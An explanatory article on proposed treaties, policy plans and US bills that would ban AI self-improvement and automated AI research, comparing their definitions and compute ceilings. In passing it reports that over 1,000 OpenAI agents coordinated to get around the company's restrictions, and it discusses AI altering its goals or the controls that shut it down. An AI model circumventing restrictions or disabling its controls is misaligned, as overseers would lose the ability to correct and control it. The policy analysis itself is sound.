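# Treaty drafts and governance plans that target AI self-improvement and automated AI research

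## What the proposals are and why they single out automated AI research

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and two members of the US Congress have proposed treaties, policy plans and a bill that would halt AI development before anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several of the drafters also worry about an earlier stage, automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI (the ideas, code, experiments and analysis) with little or no human labour. They fear this stage would set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

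Most of the proposals rely on a compute ceiling, a legal limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one model. They limit hardware, even though AI self-improvement is largely a matter of software, because of how companies build AI models and how much of that process an outsider can see.

### Training, inference and algorithmic progress

A modern AI model is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network scores well on its tasks. Nobody can read the finished weights the way a programmer reads code. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) likens trying to read them to looking for thoughts inside a brain.

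Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the total is called the model's training compute. After the main training run, developers usually do post-training, which is further training of the existing model. One example is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. It also needs chips, but a single use takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and whoever holds the weights can run many copies at once.

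More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so legislators already use compute as a first filter. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) cite the EU's AI Act, which treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. They also report the objection that this link between compute and capability has been observed but is not a scientific law.

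The link also shifts from year to year because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of annual gains from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on model size and how much of the training process the estimate covers.

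Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, because chips are physical objects and few firms make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Scher and colleagues, published a short guide to their draft. According to this *Summary*, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A leading developer needs thousands of these chips, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

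Capability is much harder for an inspector to measure than compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon, so even a clear test result may say little about the danger. Testing also has to wait until a model has been trained, whereas a compute ceiling applies before training begins.

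### The argument for stopping before AI can do the research

The argument begins with the small number of people who have the skills to advance frontier AI, which Scher and colleagues put at a few thousand, or at most tens of thousands. A model that could do their work would remove that limit, because a company short of researchers could buy more inference instead. The independent forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for automating AI research. Aguirre expects runaway growth in capability once AI systems match humans at AI research, and calls that point a "critical threshold".

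In a runaway, AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would yield a more capable model from the same chips, and that model would do the next round of research better and faster. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. Scher and colleagues think such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

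Courts, regulators and safety researchers would not speed up to match. Cunningham and colleagues, who write as economists and propose no treaty, expect sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. The drafters see this lag as the central danger. They believe nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably pursue human aims (the alignment problem), and nobody can predict when during training a model becomes dangerous.

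Faster research would also weaken the ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run needs 10,000 chips today to reach some dangerous level of capability. If that number falls by two-thirds each year, the same result takes about 40 chips after five years and five chips after seven. If AI researchers tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, reaching five chips would take two years and four months instead of seven years. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) already required the parties to meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, because dangerous systems would need less compute over time.

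Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone creates artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across all cognitive domains) that could automate AI research, because a limit on training has no effect on a model that already exists. If that model can do AI research, its owner needs only inference to use it, and the algorithms it finds can make up for the chips its owner can't use under the ceiling. Governments would then have to control what people run as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

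This part of the argument does not depend on automation. Human researchers produced the threefold yearly gain largely by themselves, and that gain would make a fixed ceiling less effective each year. Automated research would make the ceiling lose its effect faster and less predictably.

### How strong the feedback is

The main doubt is whether adding AI researchers would speed up research much if other inputs stay scarce. AI companies test ideas by training trial models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If they have to share the same chips, a great many AI researchers may get little further than a few. Human judgement could also be scarce. If AI agents write good code but choose poor experiments, the speed of research will depend on the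 people who choose well. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect bursts of rapid progress that fade. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a chip, but these gains can reach a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. Overall progress is then limited by the parts of the work where AI helps less.

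They also point to evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, so new methods helped partly because compute was growing at the same time. In the extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues write as C = min(A, T) × T, capability C stops rising once training compute T stops growing, however good the algorithms A become. A ceiling would then limit the gains from better algorithms as well as the size of runs. The measured effect is milder but still important. Counting only the main training run, progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. At 1.5-fold a year, the 10,000-chip run would need some 1,300 chips after five years, compared with about 40 at the threefold rate. The drafters' expectation that a ceiling would fail quickly depends on the higher rate.

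Cunningham and colleagues turn the dispute into something that can, in principle, be measured. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and training compute stopped growing, which is close to the situation a ceiling would create. In their simplest version the answer is yes if three quantities multiply to more than one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

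Each quantity is an elasticity or a ratio of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Capability is measured as the exponential of the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built by the research group Epoch AI. A one per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency raises this measure by about 6.5 per cent. The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

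The companies' own figures for 2026, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, show AI doing much more of the work, but not yet enough to pass the threshold. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that its models made them about four times as productive, and the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold productivity gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 per cent a point, from which they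 conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself. The estimate could be too high or too low. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefit of each point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

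Forecasters disagree about how soon that could change. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a different event, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues stress that AI could take over all of AI research without a lasting acceleration, if new ideas become harder to find quickly enough. A treaty that forbids automated research might therefore forbid something manageable, but one that waits for measured acceleration would take effect only after the systems causing it exist, which is the situation the drafters most want to avoid.

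### The documents

The proposals range from a finished treaty text to a two-page summary of a bill, and some people wrote more than one. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture when he published the 2023 draft, which Scholefield and colleagues credit to him and Akash Wasil. A year later he, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a fuller plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It starts with national laws meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions to keep the arrangement stable, and leaves the science of controllable AI for last. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed the earlier proposals before writing their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

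Scher and colleagues wrote their draft after tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and they offer it to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The newest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would bind only the United States but direct its government to seek agreements abroad. They had not released the full text when they announced the bill on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

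| Document | Authors | Date | Legal form | What it mainly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | Draft treaty | AI systems above a compute ceiling; human-level AI and ASI at any level of compute |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues, ControlAI | October 2024 | Policy plan for national laws and, later, international institutions | AI systems that improve AI systems, escape their environment or exceed set limits on general intelligence |
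| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay with policy recommendations | Training and running AI above hard caps on compute |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, Existential Risk Observatory | March 2025 | Proposal for a treaty | Development above a compute threshold without audits, or against an order to pause |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Draft international agreement in fifteen articles | ASI; training above a compute ceiling; research that leads towards ASI or undermines verification |
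| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Announced September 2026 | US federal bill | ASI, permanently; advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place |

Of the six, only *A Narrow Path* draws its red line at automated AI research. Miotti and colleagues list "No AIs improving AIs" among the conditions that any safe arrangement must meet, so the prohibition would apply even to an AI far short of superintelligence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose proposal is not among the six, also sets its thresholds on automated AI research, but the consequence of crossing one is much milder. IFP would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

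Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence and stop AI development before research is automated. Their restrictions cover research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence, and would apply to human researchers now, well before any machine could take over the work. Aguirre reasons in a similar way but sets a lower limit, because he wants to keep AGI from being built at all. His reasons include war, the concentration of power, and the runaway self-improvement that AI systems doing research could start.

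The remaining three do not single out automated research in their main prohibitions. Miotti's 2023 text would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence, which would cover most systems able to replace a research team. Scholefield and colleagues leave the decision to auditors and a network of AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. They do cite a list of dangerous capabilities from earlier work on evaluations, and AI development is one of its many items. Sanders and Casar do not mention self-improvement or automated research in their summary. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill mainly by loss of control, and in particular by the discovery in July 2026 that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get around the company's restrictions.

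Where a treaty draws the line would matter most for a system with uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow skills such as writing and optimising software than across all human abilities. An AI with these narrow skills might do much of the work of an AI laboratory and still fail a legal test for superintelligence that requires human-level performance in many fields, so a ban on superintelligence alone could miss it. To stop it, a treaty would need either a rule against the research itself or a compute ceiling low enough to prevent anyone from training the system.

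## How the texts define the AI self-improvement they forbid

A law can forbid an activity (one AI builds or improves another), a capability (a system could do the work of AI researchers) or a result (someone has made a superintelligence). The choice largely determines when the prohibition starts to apply. A rule on the activity applies as soon as a company uses one model to build or improve another, even if both are weak. A rule on capability applies to any model that could do the research, even if its owner uses it only to answer customers' emails. If the law forbids only the result, a company can legally automate its whole research department as long as none of its models is a superintelligence.

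### Rules against the activity

*A Narrow Path* has the broadest wording. Its full condition is "No AIs improving AIs", and Miotti and colleagues explain that no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs".

The plan uses "AIs" to mean systems produced by training, not programs that people write by hand. Without this distinction, the condition would ban all machine learning, because every training run relies on an ordinary program, called an optimiser, to adjust the model's weights. Engineers could therefore keep improving models with software they had written themselves, but could not give the same job to a trained model. The distinction suits the plan's purpose because people can read a hand-written program that improves a model, but they cannot read a trained model.

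Miotti and colleagues also exempt small contributions by AI. An engineer may let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typos or have an AI write trivial functions (short, routine pieces of a program). A language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters would break the rule.

The plan's condition is meant to address two dangers. AI systems that improve one another could set off an unforeseen intelligence explosion, so the plan would keep the feedback slow enough for people to supervise. A determined developer could also use AI to get around the law's other limits. The condition applies regardless of how capable the models are, so regulators would not have to measure and update a capability threshold, but they would have to decide what counts as a major role.

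Scientists from China and the West agreed on a less sweeping rule in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of conferences on the extreme risks of AI. One of the red lines in their statement is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid it by giving a successor a different name or design.

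Under this wording, an AI may contribute a great deal to research as long as people approve the work and take part in it, but it is unclear how much they must do. An engineer who chooses each experiment and starts each training run clearly gives both approval and assistance, while one who approves a month of work in advance and reads a report at the end has hardly assisted. The words "should be able to" also suggest a limit on what the system can do, as well as on what its owner lets it do. On that reading, a model capable of running the whole process alone would be forbidden even if its owner never let it do so.

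Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, plans a US bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would forbid recursive self-improvement by name. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill in September, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, without human involvement, alter their main goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would end once federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, so they would eventually become a licensing rule. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI.

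An investigator could apply the part about objectives and controls fairly easily, by looking for an altered instruction or a disabled switch. The word "recursively" is harder to apply. Suppose a company's model A helps its engineers build model B, and B then helps them build model C. If the ban covers only a loop that runs without people, the company has not broken it. If it is enough that each generation helps build the next, the company broke the law when B started work on C, and many of its competitors probably did too. A looser phrase, such as a ban on AI that can train itself, would be even harder to apply, because a model already takes part in its own training when it practises on problems it has generated, although people designed the procedure and can stop it.

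### Rules against the capability

Scher and colleagues want to prevent AGI that could automate AI research. They describe this target as a capability, but under their draft a developer breaks the agreement by violating limits on training compute or certain kinds of research, not by reaching that capability.

A legal test for that ability would be difficult to write. AI research includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and a model may do some of these much better than others. Its score would also depend on the software around it, which can give it tools and a memory or let it work alongside copies of itself. After a model passed, better software could make the same weights much more capable. Companies would also have little reason to test their models hard, since they would lose the product if it scored high.

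The rule would also affect people who have no interest in AI research. An AI researcher's skills are mostly general, such as programming, mathematics and careful reading of data. A bank or a hospital may want a model with the same skills, but a ban on the capability would prevent them from having one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial uses of AI, but they accept this loss because they think a race towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

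The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September, includes a capability rule that was missing from the summary they issued at the start of the month. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters the same day that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams, a progressive news site, explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

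An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions or writes itself a new tool has arguably modified its own functions, even though its weights are the same and it may be no more dangerous than before. Training a separate, better model is more serious, but an agent that does so leaves itself unchanged. If the legal language is as brief as the list in Roll Call, a court could apply it to the first agent and not the second. The item on deception has a similar weakness, since almost any chatbot can say something false if a user asks it to play a part.

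### Rules against the result

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have bills to ban superintelligent AI. Drafters do not all define superintelligence the same way. In their agreement, Scher and colleagues define it as a system whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The American Act also has a test based on the harm a system could do, along with a second test that compares the system with people. A system that meets either test is illegal under the Act.

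Sanders and Casar raised the performance threshold in their definition between their two announcements. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition, which Common Dreams quotes, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, so an AI that only equals people would no longer qualify. That could exempt the human-level AI researcher, the system that Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. The earlier wording could have covered too much, because models in 2026 already match people at many tasks and a prosecutor could argue that those tasks make up a broad range.

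The bill's test of harm covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the test applies to a system with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute" such an outcome. Because the test concerns capabilities, the government would not have to wait for an attempt. It would still have to show that a system could succeed, which nobody can safely test by experiment.

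A company therefore could not tell from either test whether its next training run was legal, and the drafters rely on other rules that apply earlier. The main one in the agreement by Scher and colleagues is the compute ceiling. The Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has issued safety rules. During the pause, frontier developers would have to stop building new models, with or without help from AI. In the short term, the pause would do far more than the definition of superintelligence to stop automated research.

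Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A company might never publicly deploy a model it builds to do its own research. In that case, the department would have to rely on the advance plan and the ban on precursor characteristics.

### The wordings applied to current practice

These definitions differ widely on four kinds of work. The oldest is automated hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how large a step the optimiser takes each time it adjusts the weights. In an automated search, a program tries many combinations, often on small models, and keeps the one that works best.

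A coding assistant writes and fixes software at an engineer's request. In an AI laboratory, that software includes the programs that prepare data, run experiments and train the next model.

Developers also use one model to produce training data for another. The older model may write answers for the newer one to imitate, or grade the newer model's attempts so that training can reward the good ones. People could do this grading, but they are slower and cost more.

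Finally, a laboratory can give a research project to AI agents, which write the code, run the experiments and report the results, while a person sets the goal and checks in occasionally. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two disclosures by leading laboratories in one week of September showed that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself.

No court or regulator has applied any of the wordings to such work, so the table gives the most natural reading of each. It leaves out the Act's temporary pause, which would apply regardless of the method a developer used.

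| Wording | Automated hyperparameter search | Coding assistant for a laboratory's engineers | Model that grades or writes training data | Research agents under light supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*: no AIs improving AIs | Allowed if people wrote the search program | Allowed for typing errors and trivial functions, banned in a major role | Probably banned | Banned |
| Beijing red line: no self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people approve and take part | Doubtful: approval, but little assistance |
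| Khanna's bill: no recursive self-improvement until an agency approves | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear if each model trains the next | Probably banned if the agents work on their own successor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: no capacity to modify its own functions | Allowed | Unclear, depends on the assistant's abilities | Unclear, depends on the model's abilities | Probably banned if the agents can change themselves |
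| MIRI's aim, read as a rule: no AI that could automate AI research | Allowed | Depends on the model behind it | Depends on the model | Banned if the agents need little human help |
| Superintelligence, as defined in the Act and in MIRI's draft | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only *A Narrow Path* would clearly ban ordinary practice in 2026. Its exceptions fit an assistant that finishes a line of code, but engineers now give assistants whole tasks. If the productivity estimates from METR's survey and Anthropic's staff are right, people would produce 30 to 75 per cent less without their AI tools, so a regulator could hardly call the tools' contribution minor.

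The distinction between hand-written and trained systems also has an odd effect on hyperparameter search. Engineers could choose settings with a statistical program they wrote themselves, but they might break the rule if a language model proposed the same settings. The new model would be the same either way, and the only difference would be whether anyone could inspect the program that chose the settings. Being able to inspect it matters a good deal when the program redesigns the whole training method, but very little when it picks a step size.

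At the other extreme, the definitions of superintelligence would permit all four kinds of work, and even a laboratory with no human researchers, until one of its models met the definition. If progress by then is as fast as the drafters fear, the authorities might have only months to notice.

Under the Beijing red line and Khanna's bill, whether an activity is forbidden usually depends on what the people in the laboratory do. This lets ordinary engineering continue, but it also makes it easy for companies to comply only on paper. A company could have an engineer approve every experiment that its AI agents propose. If they propose several hundred a day, the engineer will have little time to review each one. To prevent this, a law would have to specify what the engineer must understand before approving an experiment.

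Work on training data is the hardest case to classify. When an older model grades training data for a newer one, the grades determine what the new model learns, and the older model's errors or biases can pass to it, although the grading itself looks like a clerical task. If each generation does this for the next, AI systems shape their successors in a loop, even though people choose every experiment and start every run.

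In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, Jackson discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This focus on configurations is useful because the same model may do routine work in one arrangement and dangerous work in another. A regulator who took this approach could look at who chooses the experiments and whether the results go into the model's own successor. A coding assistant that follows an engineer's orders would then count as routine, but agents that choose their own experiments in order to train their successor would not.

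The line between permitted and forbidden AI self-improvement is far from settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. The institute is working with developers and researchers on guidance for managing the risk. A criminal law or treaty has to be more precise than guidance, which can leave borderline cases to judgement, because companies need to know beforehand whether their work is forbidden.

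### The dispute over "No AIs improving AIs"

Soon after *A Narrow Path* came out in October 2024, a critic tentatively argued that its ban on AIs improving AIs weakened the whole plan. The ban seemed extreme to the critic. Of the other three conditions, the bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on "unbounded" AI seemed reasonable, and the limit on general intelligence possibly did too.

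The critic reasoned that if the other three conditions already rule out dangerous systems, this one adds protection in only two situations. Developers might accidentally create a forbidden model because AI-driven progress had outpaced them, or malicious developers might use AI to create one sooner. The critic thought the likelihood and importance of such an accident were fairly controversial, and that other measures would deal better with malicious developers.

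The critic thought competitive laboratories would fight this extra protection because it interfered so directly with research, which is what they exist to do. Policymakers might then stop taking the rest of the plan seriously. The critic preferred a simpler set of conditions with a lower "safety tax", meaning the speed and performance that developers give up for safety. These conditions would centre on control evaluations, which test whether a developer could keep a model from causing harm even if the model tried to.

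The critic also doubted that anyone could separate major from minor contributions. A function that runs a hyperparameter search seemed trivial to the critic, though its purpose is to improve a model. Many programmers let an AI assistant draft functions they could have written themselves more slowly, then edit the drafts. It is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its contribution counts as major. The critic expected the boundary to be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful.

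A defender of the condition can question whether the other three would work. They require someone to judge what a model can do, and testers cannot yet certify that a model is safe. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson (2025) looked for weaknesses in all six of the plan's policies and concluded that the ones on capabilities are not technically sound. This was a short entry in a policy hackathon, so it carries limited weight, but it suggests that the conditions the critic preferred also have definition problems. A rule on the activity avoids one of these problems, because a regulator can find out what job a company has given its model without measuring everything the model could do.

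The condition would also help to protect the compute ceiling. Limiting a malicious developer's chips is the obvious way to stop them, but it works less well as algorithms improve. Once an AI at a law-abiding company finds a more efficient training method and the company publishes it or someone steals it, a malicious developer can use it without having any AI researchers. The critic considered only what malicious developers might do with AI themselves, but other companies' automated research could help them just as much. A limit on the capability of individual models would not prevent that unless it also excluded models able to do such research.

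The evidence on accidents is still mixed. The laboratories' disclosures make an acceleration easier to imagine than it was in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. Someone who thinks runaway feedback is unlikely could accept all the recent figures and still find the condition too burdensome. The best defense of the condition is that a government that waited for proof would act too late.

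The legal scholar Salib (2026) raises a different doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Salib disputes the standard account, in which an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib also warns that too much attention to an insignificant danger could lead people to overlook significant ones, such as the possibility that humans build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI. That warning would be a serious objection to a treaty that restricted only self-improvement, but Miotti and colleagues also limit general intelligence, whoever does the research. An AI's own wishes matter less here in any case, since a company can tell its agents to work on their successor even if they would not have chosen to.

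The politics have changed since 2024 in ways that help both sides. Khanna and Casar now name recursive self-improvement as something to ban, so the idea is no longer too extreme for members of Congress to support. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. But the Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, calling for "a more measured approach". As their sponsors describe them, neither bill singles out the everyday use of coding assistants. A rule that did would face stronger resistance than in 2024 because laboratories now depend on these assistants much more.

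The defender has no good answer on where to draw the line between major and minor. A narrower rule could instead let trained models write the code that engineers ask for, but bar them from choosing experiments or supplying the data and grades from which another model learns. This would spare coding assistants and stop most research agents. Developers would still lose the common method of training one model on another's data and grades. A company could also get around the rule by having an engineer approve choices that its agents had in effect already made.

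## Where the compute ceilings are set and how the numbers were chosen

A compute ceiling limits how many operations a training run can use. An inspector needs to check only how many the run used, not whether people or AI agents planned it. Drafters disagree widely about where to set the limit. The lowest proposed threshold for regulation is 10^21 FLOP, and the highest for a ban is 10^27 FLOP, a million times more.

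### The levels and what they trigger

The treaty that Miotti published in 2023 sets two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit developing, possessing or using a system. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that year. By the usual estimate, its training took about 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the higher threshold, so the treaty, read literally, would have required governments to switch it off.

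Miotti and Wasil also wrote a policy paper that, according to Scholefield and colleagues, would let an international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium develop models above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty has no such exception, although it provides for talks on an agency that would study how to control very powerful systems. One critic welcomed the omission, arguing that if nobody can be sure a model above the limit is safe, it is no safer in the hands of an international body. If the limit is so low that crossing it is harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own projects. A joint laboratory could ease this dilemma by exceeding the limit in small steps and testing each model before building the next, but it would depend on tests that cannot yet show that a model is safe.

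Another treaty proposal from 2023, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would forbid anyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues also list proposals by Robert Trager and colleagues, who would begin international regulation at 10^24 FLOP, and by the campaign group PauseAI, which would begin it at 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI would also apply tests based on the number of weights in a model and whether its developer expects it to surpass GPT-4. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid numbers and would forbid development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold.

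The draft by Scher and colleagues sets three levels of control based on training compute. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without asking permission. Between that and 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, a government must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. The coalition's technical body can follow the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Training above the Strict Threshold is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

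The remaining ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, and Scher and colleagues intend it for models that already exist. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those files, but they may be able to stop people from changing the models much. Under the draft, any further training of a pre-agreement model is therefore classed as post-training.

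In a separate brief for governments, ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, proposes a national regulator with three tiers of licence for developers and operators. A company would need a training licence and a detailed plan for reducing the risks before it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, crossing the compute threshold would lead to audits before any pause, so a badly chosen threshold would do less harm than it would under a ban.

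Aguirre's limit is the most permissive. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a separate limit on how fast a model may run.

The table puts these levels in order, together with two laws and five models for comparison.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposal, law or model | Effect above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti, 2023 treaty | Regulation, with proof of safeguards |
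| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues, Monitored Threshold | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues, post-training limit | Ban on larger changes to existing models |
| 10^23 | Bilge | Development only in a joint laboratory |
| 10^24 | Miotti, 2023 treaty | Ban on development, possession and use |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, Strict Threshold | Ban on training, with exceptions |
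| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | International regulation |
| 3×10^24 | Model: DeepSeek-V3 | |
| 4×10^24 | Model: DeepSeek-R1 | |
| 5×10^24 | Model: gpt-oss-120b | |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Regulation, with tests before further development |
| 10^25 | ControlAI, licensing brief | Training licence |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| 2×10^25 | Model: GPT-4 | |
| 2.5×10^25 | Bilge | Ban |
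| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Duties for developers of frontier models |
| 5×10^26 | Model: Grok 4 | |
| 10^27 | *Keep the Future Human* | Ban on training |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates because OpenAI and xAI have not published their own. The list ends with a model from July 2025 because comparable estimates are missing for the closed models of 2026.

MIRI's Strict Threshold is 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute, while Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice Grok 4's training compute. A developer that has doubled its largest training run since the summer of 2025 could already have reached Aguirre's cap, and outsiders could not tell without published figures. Aguirre's cap would therefore stop growth at roughly the present size or slightly above it, while MIRI's would forbid new models of a size that companies already train routinely.

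Existing laws set their thresholds at 10^25 FLOP or higher, and a developer that crosses them takes on duties but may continue. A reader of MIRI's published explanation of its thresholds warned that politicians might dismiss 10^24 FLOP as extreme, since regulators do not yet consider a model of that size to be at the frontier. The reader suspected that the thresholds in existing laws were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. MIRI agreed and said this was why its explanation focused on safety.

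### What counts towards the total

Two treaties with the same compute ceiling can permit different models, because drafters count operations differently. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second, so developers use them where they can. The 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting shorter ones. A company that trained its model with 8-bit numbers could argue that it had used hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

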